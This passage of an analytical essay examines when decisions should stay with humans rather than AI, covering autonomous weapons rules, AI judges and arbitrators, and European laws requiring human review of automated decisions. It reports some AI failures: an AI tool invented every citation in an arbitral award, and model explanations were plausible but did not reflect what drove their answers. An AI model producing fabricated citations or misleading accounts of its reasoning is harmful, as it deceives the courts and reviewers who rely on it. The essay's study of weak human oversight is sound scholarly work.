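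A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is a stronger commitment than the directive contains. The official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. This reason for human authority doesn't depend on the operator having better judgement than the software.

Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) appeared. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, to keep pace with AI's capabilities. This gives a "not yet" rule the review date that such rules usually lack. An annual review could expand the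 human role as well as reduce it, but people outside the Pentagon could check the reasoning only if the criteria for either decision were published.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and assigned the checking of them to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it later that month.

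On nuclear weapons, the draft bill drops the word "appropriate". It bars the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", however reliable the system is. One can defend this on intrinsic grounds, but there is also a strong contingent defence. A single mistake could kill millions, and no one can run enough realistic trials to show that the error rate is low enough. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But the bar wouldn't stop AI from producing such a warning or choosing nuclear targets. A president who gives the final order with a few minutes to decide might depend almost completely on the AI.

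Outside the US, the usual phrase for the human involvement that any use of force should require is *meaningful human control*. People disagree about what it covers, particularly whether setting a weapon's target type, area and time limit is enough. On 18 November 2026, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Six days later its president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond the limits of human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). That limit applies to every technology, with no exception for a more capable one.

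In the week of the first statement, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to consider a draft set of rules and decide whether to negotiate a treaty. According to the ICRC, the draft requires human judgement and control and sets out measures for achieving them. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC wanted negotiators to add the ban on targeting people, and to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The borrowed bus would then be off limits to autonomous weapons even while it carried troops, so they wouldn't need to recognise when it had stopped carrying them.

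The talks ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties must agree to any result, so some observers and former military officials suggest preparing to negotiate elsewhere. Negotiating elsewhere could produce a stricter treaty, but countries that build the weapons could decline to join it.

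## Courts: whether judging needs a human judge

An ultrasound can show whether a doctor read a heart correctly, but nothing that happens later shows whether a judge was right to give a tenant another month to pay. Courts therefore lack the usual way of finding out whether humans or machines decide better, and people have had to argue about what good judging is.

In his year-end report for 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts, who heads the US federal courts, observed that cameras have replaced line judges at many tennis tournaments because a ball either hit the line or didn't. Legal decisions, he wrote, often involve grey areas that "still require application of human judgment" (Fortune, 2024). Roberts expected human judges to "be around for a while", but he also expected AI to change their work significantly, especially in trial courts (Howe, *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect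 judiciary*). The words "still" and "for a while" make this a "not yet" argument. Roberts also worried that AI risks "dehumanizing the law", as quoted by NCJA, an American criminal justice association. More capable machines might make that worse.

EU legislators also wanted human judges, but didn't claim that machines judge badly. In the EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024), they wrote that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". (A recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty by itself.) They mentioned bias, error and opacity as reasons to class AI that helps judges apply the law as "high-risk", which brings stricter requirements, but gave no separate reason for keeping the final decision human. The quoted words could mean that machines shouldn't make the final decision yet, or that they shouldn't however well they judge, which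 was Weizenbaum's view of computers as judges. If somebody built a system with fewer errors and less bias than the judges it assists, only the first reading could allow it to make the final decision.

### Two experiments

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. If only the law matters, the ruling should depend on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seems.

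Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy didn't. The judges did the opposite, while law students who had taken the same test resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but this didn't work.

The size of the sympathy effect is uncertain because the 31 judges were spread over four versions, with about eight judges per version. American judges also seldom hear war crimes appeals. A follow-up with newer models, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case and a study of 61 federal judges. In this case, a passenger is hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, says the case varied in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether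 the court had to apply a rule (such as a speed limit) or a standard (such as "drive with reasonable care").

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. The judges did somewhat better with the rule than with the standard, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. I'd treat GPT-5's perfect score with some caution where the standard applied. Standards are meant to leave room for judgement, so a judge who weighed the same facts differently may have disagreed with the researchers' answer without making a mistake.

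### A better judge or a worse one

Posner and Saran point out that most people wouldn't think the students qualified to be judges, although the students followed the law much as GPT-4o did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The question suggests that judges learn from experience when to depart from a rule. That may be true, but experience may also just make them more confident in their own sympathies.

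Formalists think a judge's job is to apply the law as it stands, so that people in the same position get the same result. On this view, sympathy that changes the result is a mistake, and GPT-4o was the better judge. Legal realists observe that judges are influenced by fairness, experience and social context as well as by rules. Many people also approve of this, because rule-makers can't foresee every case. On their view, GPT-4o may have missed something.

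A further experiment could narrow this disagreement by varying the reason the litigant is sympathetic. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant whose rent arrived a day late. In one version the tenant was in hospital, and in another she is merely charming. A judge who relents only in the first version is responding to something many people think should count, while one who relents in both is showing favouritism. Sympathy influences both judges, so we can't tell from that finding alone whether a judge is showing wisdom or bias.

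The judges' decisions in the car accident case are harder to explain as wisdom, because a judge who misreads where an accident happened isn't using experience to temper the law. Posner said the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

Posner attributes the models' strictness to their learning from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out the real motives. If so, a developer might be able to train a model to make exceptions. But someone would then have to specify how much sympathy to show and to whom, which courts have rarely had to do in public.

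A summary of the first paper, Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), is more confident, recommending that AI be used in ways that respect "the unique value of human judgment". Anthropic's Claude wrote that summary, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. The experiment showed that human judges decide differently from AI, which is not in itself a reason to value the difference.

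### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes a way to test machine judges that doesn't require first agreeing on a theory of judging. A program and, say, ten average performers all do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the work without knowing who did it. For judges, the tasks are legal opinions and the panel might consist of retired judges. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average contestant's do. It doesn't have to match the best judge in the country, because most litigants don't get the best judge. A program for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appellate judges who are the usual candidates.

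Volokh evaluates a machine's opinions by whether they persuade experts, because experts disagree about which decisions are fair, wise or correct. An expert who is persuaded by an opinion, and not merely impressed by its cleverness, believes the result is right by their own standard. He thinks it would be odd for an expert to keep agreeing with a machine's decisions and still call it a bad judge.

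He uses the same idea to design a program that judges cases. For each possible result *r*, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M*(*r*). It then estimates how persuasive the panel would find that opinion, *P*(*M*(*r*)), and picks the result with the highest estimate. Software that can write excellent briefs for either side would therefore need only a way to estimate persuasiveness to become a judge.

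Volokh would start with programs that draft opinions for human judges. If the judges almost never needed to change the drafts, the program could decide cases itself, much as a law firm stops checking every brief an associate writes once it makes her a partner. He sees a drawback in keeping a human editor, who may bring back prejudices that the program lacks. He accepts that the US Constitution would need amending first, since it assumes human judges.

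The argument is weakest where it assumes that the more persuasive opinion is the better one. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's decision because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. The arbitrator had found the text good enough to sign, and a panel that read such an opinion without looking up the cases might also approve it. Volokh's panel could check citations, though, so this is mainly a reason to give the panel enough time and access to a law library.

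Good writing causes a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose a tenant clearly ought to win, and an average judge's opinion for her persuades eight of ten evaluators. A very eloquent program could persuade all ten that she should win, or nine that she should lose. If it wrongly picks the landlord, it still beats the judge by nine to eight. Under Volokh's design, the program is supposed to choose the result that would persuade the most evaluators, but it has to predict their votes, and a lead of ten to nine is easy to misjudge. A clumsier writer might persuade eight evaluators for the tenant and only three for the landlord, which is a clearer lead. So as the program's writing improves, its choice of result could get worse while its test score goes up.

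Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation by skilled advocates. But he also cites research in which judges' feelings about litigants influenced their decisions in ways the law didn't authorise, and the war crimes experiment suggests the same. One could check the panel by giving half its members the program's best opinion for the tenant and the other half its best opinion for the landlord. In a close case, each half might reasonably agree with the opinion it read. If each half also did so in cases with a clear answer, the test would be measuring eloquence.

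A panel that reads opinions one at a time can also miss a pattern, such as a program deciding every close case in the landlord's favour and giving good reasons each time. Volokh proposes separate tests for prejudice and another for fact-finding. In the fact-finding test, contestants would watch recorded testimony from witnesses who are lying, mistaken or truthful, in cases where the organisers know what happened. I find this part of the proposal more convincing because a wrong answer would fail however well it was written.

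The disagreement about sympathy also remains. A panel of strict formalists and one of more lenient judges could give the same program opposite marks, so whoever appoints the panel is choosing a theory of judging. A legislature could at least make that choice openly.

### Facts and values in the same decision

Schneier would keep machines out of part of a judge's job altogether. He distinguishes questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from questions of judgement, such as "What's the right thing to do here?" He wants the most accurate tool for questions of fact. Questions of judgement have no single right answer and depend on what a society values, so he expects people to keep answering them.

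Most court decisions contain both kinds of question. In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial. If 200 defendants each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to turn up, jailing all of them would prevent about 40 absences and lock up about 160 people who would have come. Better software might divide them into 100 people with a 5 per cent risk and 100 with a 35 per cent risk. Jailing only the second group would prevent about 35 absences and lock up about 65 people who would have come. That would spare about 95 people from needless detention, but the court would still have to decide whether preventing 35 absences justifies jailing the other 65. The forecast is also hard to check, because nobody finds out whether the jailed defendants would have turned up.

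Setting damages also involves both calculation and value judgement. An injured plumber's lost wages can mostly be calculated. Pain has no market price, so putting a figure on it is a value judgement. Software could predict what juries usually award for a broken leg, which is a question of fact, but someone has to decide whether to follow those awards.

The distinction helps separate the parts of a decision, but it doesn't show that a judge must make the value judgement in each case. Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk for bail. In England and Wales, the government already sets a compensation tariff for the pain caused by many whiplash injuries. Schneier allows for this, suggesting that people could work out the rules and machines could apply them and "kick the hard cases back to us".

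That arrangement works only if the machine can identify hard cases. If a town bans vehicles from its park and an ambulance drives in to reach an injured child, a system that issues the fine has treated a hard case as an easy one. Identifying hard cases is a large part of what Roberts meant by judgement, and the models' strictness in the two experiments is a reason to test for that ability before relying on it. A commenter on Schneier's essay noted that people once thought grandmaster chess needed a human too, and asked what we should do when someone claims that a system is better at an ethical question. Schneier would have to answer that "better" has no agreed meaning there, but people do call some judges better than others.

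### Judges who could be judged

In a case that could go either way, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This preference can't rest on ability, because people are no better than machines at flipping coins.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, develop a full argument of this sort. They expect the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors which machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves. They rely instead on *role-reversibility*, the principle that people who make decisions in a democracy should also be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day stand trial for theft herself. That may make her judge more carefully, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson care mainly that it makes the trial a case of citizens governing one another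 as equals. A program can't go to prison, however accurate its verdicts are, so they would accept robot judges only once robots could also be defendants.

Machines still lack what the argument requires, but that is a position in society rather than a skill, so no benchmark can test for it. One problem with the argument is that a federal judge with a salary for life is very unlikely to face eviction. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the law applies to the judge as it does to anyone else, even if the odds differ. That reply doesn't work for a youth court, where an adult judge can no longer be a defendant, unless having once been young is enough. The argument fits juries better than career judges, and its main example is the criminal jury.

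Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, and that a court with AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For example, if the aim is to stop people from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, it might be enough that the legislators who set the program's rules have to live under those rules. Someone who thinks being judged by an equal matters in itself won't accept this substitute.

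Defendants might also prefer accuracy. Suppose human courts convict 40 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a machine would convict 10. An innocent defendant would have good reason to choose the machine, and requiring a human judge for the sake of defendants' equality would lead to 30 more wrongful convictions for every 1,000 innocent defendants. The legal writer David Lat gives a lower-stakes example in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, where he writes that he would have accepted a "judge-bot" for his traffic ticket if it had meant an immediate ruling.

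One compromise is a right to a human judge that defendants can give up, as American defendants can often give up a jury. This respects both defendants who want to be judged by an equal and those who prefer the machine's lower error rate. It would work badly if a machine could hear a case tomorrow but the wait for a human judge was two years, because defendants waiting in jail would hardly be choosing freely.

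Henderson and Brennan-Marquez added in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. A program could shorten sentences for people who show remorse. One reason to deny that this is mercy is that only someone who might need mercy can grant it, which is the 2019 argument again. Another is that a program can't tell who deserves mercy, but that is a claim about ability, which a test could refute.

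### What courts and arbitrators now allow

Many judges already use AI for parts of their work. The law professor Ann Althouse (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that over 60 per cent of surveyed judges had used it in their work, and wonders what they counted as "using". Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the *Post* that AI instantly produces a chronology of events that would take his clerks up to an hour. Another federal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in an opinion, though the answer didn't decide the case. Judges in California are testing an AI assistant, and the people in court won't know whether it is reviewing their case (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*).

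In the EU, such tools are legal but face different requirements depending on how close they come to the decision. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a system that drafts judgments, or decisions in small claims, as high-risk. Systems that transcribe hearings or assemble chronologies from the evidence are not high-risk, nor is a program that lists factual points missing from a judge's finished draft, so long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. *Recital 61* permits both drafting and checking tools, but a judge who writes first has had to think about the case, while one who receives a complete draft may only have to agree with it. The Act also requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines what happens if courts give that job to the judges who use the systems.

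Litigants have little recourse against a judge who simply agrees with an AI. In August 2026 a US court held that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, covered a judge who had allegedly relied "wholly" on AI in an order (Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026)). A litigant may still be able to appeal against the order. But the law deliberately limits how far judges answer personally for their decisions, which makes personal accountability a weaker reason to want human judges.

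Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further. Volokh had expected this, since businesses often care more about time and money than about ceremony. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. Both parties have to opt in. AAA-ICDR trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), and limits it to disputes without live witnesses or complex facts.

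The software summarises each party's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The software then assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls this a supervised workflow and "not a robot judge", because the human remains responsible for the decision.

The parties' check is probably a better safeguard against misread documents than the arbitrator's. A builder who is owed money for a roof knows the contract and has good reason to object if the summary leaves out an invoice. The arbitrator has no stake in the result and starts from a finished draft. AAA-ICDR could learn what the arbitrator's signature adds by counting how often arbitrators change who wins, and by testing whether they catch errors planted in some drafts. It plans to extend the system to other industries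 and to larger claims, where such figures would matter more.

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, describe Arbitrus, a competing system they built that decides disputes without a human arbitrator to sign the decision. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling it, so the claim about performance needs outside evidence. The lower price matters whatever that evidence shows, because it makes no sense to spend $100,000 to recover $50,000, and people with claims of that size may otherwise get no hearing at all.

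Courts haven't settled how much an arbitrator may delegate. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to draft it. He argued that this was like handing the case to someone nobody had appointed. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that the court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds without deciding the point.

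The Quebec court annulled an award but didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, it asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. They had agreed to a decision by a human arbitrator and didn't get one. That reason would apply even if every citation had been real and the award's reasoning excellent, but it wouldn't protect the human role if a contract named a machine as the arbitrator.

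## Official decisions: laws that require a person to review

Unlike the parties to an arbitration, someone who applies for a disability benefit can't choose who decides the claim. European legislators have instead restricted automated decisions through general laws that cover welfare offices, banks and employers.

### Four laws and their reasons

France passed its data protection law in 1978, after an outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. One article restricted the use of automated profiles of a person's character or personality. Judges could not base any ruling about a person's behaviour on such a profile. Officials and companies could use one, but not as the only basis for a decision. The closest the law comes to giving a reason is its opening article, which requires that computing not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or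 freedom. That requirement doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. The law doesn't explain what a person would add to a decision, or why officials could partly rely on a profile that judges couldn't use at all.

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive included a similar rule, which *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) calls a "qualified right". The European Commission, which drafted the directive, had given two main reasons for the rule. In 1990 it said that people should have a part in decisions that mattered to them, and not be judged solely on their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's results look so objective that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second reason anticipates automation bias, but it is an awkward defence of the rule, because an employer can comply by adding a human decision-maker, who may trust the computer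 too much.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The accompanying recital mentions errors and discrimination as dangers to control when an exception applies, not as the reason for the right. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, trace the rule to constitutional values. If human dignity is the value at stake, more accurate software won't answer the objection to automated decisions.

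Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024), by contrast, applies to "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a recital adds respect for dignity and autonomy. During drafting, the European Parliament proposed that people should not intervene where this would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final text has no such exception, so it leaves open what should happen when the overseer is less reliable than the system.

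None of these laws states that machines lack judgement. The Commission came closest in 1992, when it wrote that human judgement must have its place, but it didn't explain what that judgement would contribute. Improvements in AI therefore can't directly undermine the case for these rules. But an agency that doesn't know what its reviewers are meant to contribute will struggle to tell whether they are doing their job well.

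### The 2025 and 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act changes became law in 2026. They postponed Article 14 but left its duty of human oversight unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The rules will apply to high-risk systems in listed fields, including welfare benefits, policing, credit and hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

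The delay came partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only a standard on quality management. Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

Article 22 remains in force unchanged while the EU's institutions negotiate the GDPR changes. In its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, compares the Commission's proposal with the current text. The proposal would replace people's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision. EDRi objects that the proposal turns a prohibition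 with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appears to have accepted part of that objection. Its May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus*, seems to restore the language of a right but keep the Commission's point about contracts. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported the next day that talks could begin once Parliament had agreed its own position.

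### When a person counts as involved

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, but an agency can't avoid it just by having someone click "approve", according to guidance European data protection authorities issued in 2017. The guidance says the review must be more than a "token gesture", which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

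In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had little chance of an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

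Under the ruling, what clerks usually do matters more than their formal power to disagree with the score. But the Court did not specify how much a clerk must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Counting how often clerks agree with the score wouldn't settle this, because a careful clerk with an accurate score would also agree nearly every time. An inspector would learn more from looking at what clerks did when the score was wrong.

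A weak reviewer can leave the applicant worse off than no reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the GDPR's special protections for fully automated decisions no longer apply once a person is involved. A clerk who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough to take the decision outside Article 22, and so remove the applicant's right under that article to contest the result, but not enough to find a mistake in the file.

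### What 41 policies asked of reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to depart from the software's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. For their input to count as meaningful, reviewers generally had to be able to overrule the software, understand how it worked and avoid relying on it too much.

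Green concluded that people mostly can't do this. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explaining the software's output often makes them trust it more, whether or not it is right. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, online participants estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk tool's predictions still did worse than the tool alone, and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the tool's. Seeing the predictions also raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were members of the public rather than judges, but professionals can also miss a system's errors, as the physicians with the malfunctioning AI did.

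Green's second criticism is that a useless reviewer can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. He wrote that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the results (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

He therefore proposed moving the burden of proof from the clerk to the agency, which would have to justify a system before using it. The agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it.

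Such a requirement might have prevented Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 the government used the scheme to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's annual income and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so to owe money. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method might be unlawful without new legislation. They would have found that advice harder to ignore if they had first had to publish their justification. The method was simple arithmetic, so people could have seen the flaw without understanding a complicated model.

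The legal scholar Johann Laux agrees that agencies should test human oversight, but warns that a written justification can suggest more certainty than there is. Deaths and injuries are easy to count, but it is harder to measure whether reviewers protect people's rights, because people disagree about which decisions are fair.

Laux's own proposal, which he calls "institutionalised distrust", borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and limited powers protect them if officials turn out to be incompetent or corrupt. Laux would design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be incompetent or corrupt too. Agencies would have to justify their oversight arrangements and disclose how these work. Auditors would rotate so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of being rehired, though Laux accepts that newcomers will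 know less. Groups would make some decisions, no single oversight body would have unlimited power, and people could appeal.

The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain matches made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on them. Laux thinks two is too few if the aim is better judgement, and would add a third. But two can help against false matches if either can reject a match. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 16 per cent get past both. If both miss the same ones because they trust the software in the same cases, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40 per cent still get through. The reviewers' independence therefore matters at least as much as their number.

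### When the software does the reviewer's work

The tools in Green's study mostly produced a score or a recommendation. Relins and Birks (2026), writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that review becomes much harder with general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. When a facial recognition system reports a match, an officer can use information the system didn't have, for instance that the suspect was in hospital that day, without having to check the system's calculations.

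A general-purpose model can instead do the officer's own analysis. Suppose it summarises 300 pages of statements about a child who may be at risk. The officer can compare each claim in the summary with the statement it came from, but has to read all the statements to discover that the model left out a neighbour's warning. That takes ten hours at two minutes a page, and the model was supposed to save the officer that reading. Relins and Birks therefore call it "incoherent" to expect both the full time savings and meaningful human review.

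The model's explanations don't solve this. Relins and Birks cite research in which models' explanations were plausible but didn't reflect what had determined their answers. They also cite an experiment with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An officer therefore can't take a model's well-argued report as a sign of careful work, as they might a colleague's.

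"Incoherent" is too strong for tasks where checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, such as finding the one statement that mentions a particular car. A police force could also have people read the whole file for a random sample of summaries and count the serious omissions. This wouldn't protect the child in an unsampled case, but it would show whether the force should use the model at all. Relins and Birks would reply that there is no agreed standard for a good summary. But forces already rely on human analysts' summaries without one, so a blind comparison of those with the model's would still be useful.

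Their point about "high-stakes" uses is harder to answer. A supervisor may use an incident summary to decide whether a child needs protection, even though writing the summary looks like routine paperwork. Under the AI Act, a system in a sensitive field can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only does a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A developer might describe summarising as preparatory, even though what the summary leaves out can determine the decision. Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where possible, and pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks.

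### Reviewers who no longer do the work

A reviewer who can check the analysis today may be unable to do so in five years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her idea, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves.

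They describe several ways this happens. People who approve one request after another stop reading them and lose track of what the agent is doing. Experienced programmers start taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who learn a job with AI from the beginning may never acquire the knowledge a reviewer needs. This last problem is probably the most serious for a welfare office, because a refresher course only helps caseworkers who once had that knowledge.

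Mitchell and colleagues review research on automation, self-reports and early studies of AI use, much of it about programming. The evidence that people lose attention and skill is fairly strong, and the fall in doctors' unaided detection rates in Poland supports it. How quickly a benefits officer would lose the ability to assess a claim is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include deliberate pauses in the software, rotation between tasks, and procedures that keep people practising the underlying work. All of these take time, so an agency that bought the software to save staff time has a reason to skip them.

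### Promising to defer

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich draws a more radical conclusion in *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Himmelreich argues that people using software for advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they rely on themselves in exactly the cases where the advice would help most. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who know about this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI, just as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he wouldn't be able to resist the Sirens' song. If they don't, others may make the commitment for them. An agency could do this by removing the button that lets caseworkers override the software.

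An example shows when he would be right. Of 100 benefit claims, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The caseworker gets 95 per cent of the easy claims right but only 60 per cent of the hard ones, while the software gets 90 per cent of both right. A caseworker who recognised every hard claim, and followed the software only on those, would get 76 + 18 = 94 claims right. The software alone would get 90. If the caseworker mistakes a share *m* of the hard claims for easy ones, the expected number of right decisions is

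94 − 6*m*,

because each of those 20*m* claims loses 30 percentage points of accuracy. Promising to defer is better once *m* is above two-thirds. At *m* = 1 the caseworker gets 88 claims right, and the software's advice has made no difference.

So the argument depends on how badly people misjudge difficulty, which agencies can measure by asking caseworkers to rate how hard each claim is before they see the software's advice. This probably varies between tasks, since people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed seemed to know when to trust an AI about birds but not when to trust one about hotel reviews. But if the software is also better than the caseworker at easy claims, deferring to it is better whatever the value of *m*.

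The bigger difficulty is knowing whether the software is reliable enough to justify a promise to defer to it. The example assumes that it is right 90 per cent of the time, but Robodebt's designers were wrong about their method, and a caseworker who had promised to defer would have sent out the false debts. An agency that requires its staff to defer therefore needs the evidence Green asks for even more than one that allows overrides. Requiring staff to defer would also face a legal obstacle in the EU once Article 14 applies, because people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output.

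### Review that can work

Others respond to evidence like Green's and Himmelreich's by proposing changes to the reviewer's job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A caseworker who needs three signatures to overrule a score lacks the power to affect the outcome, and one who sees only the score lacks the relevant information. The paper derives these conditions from philosophical argument, so it doesn't show that a reviewer who meets them will make better decisions.

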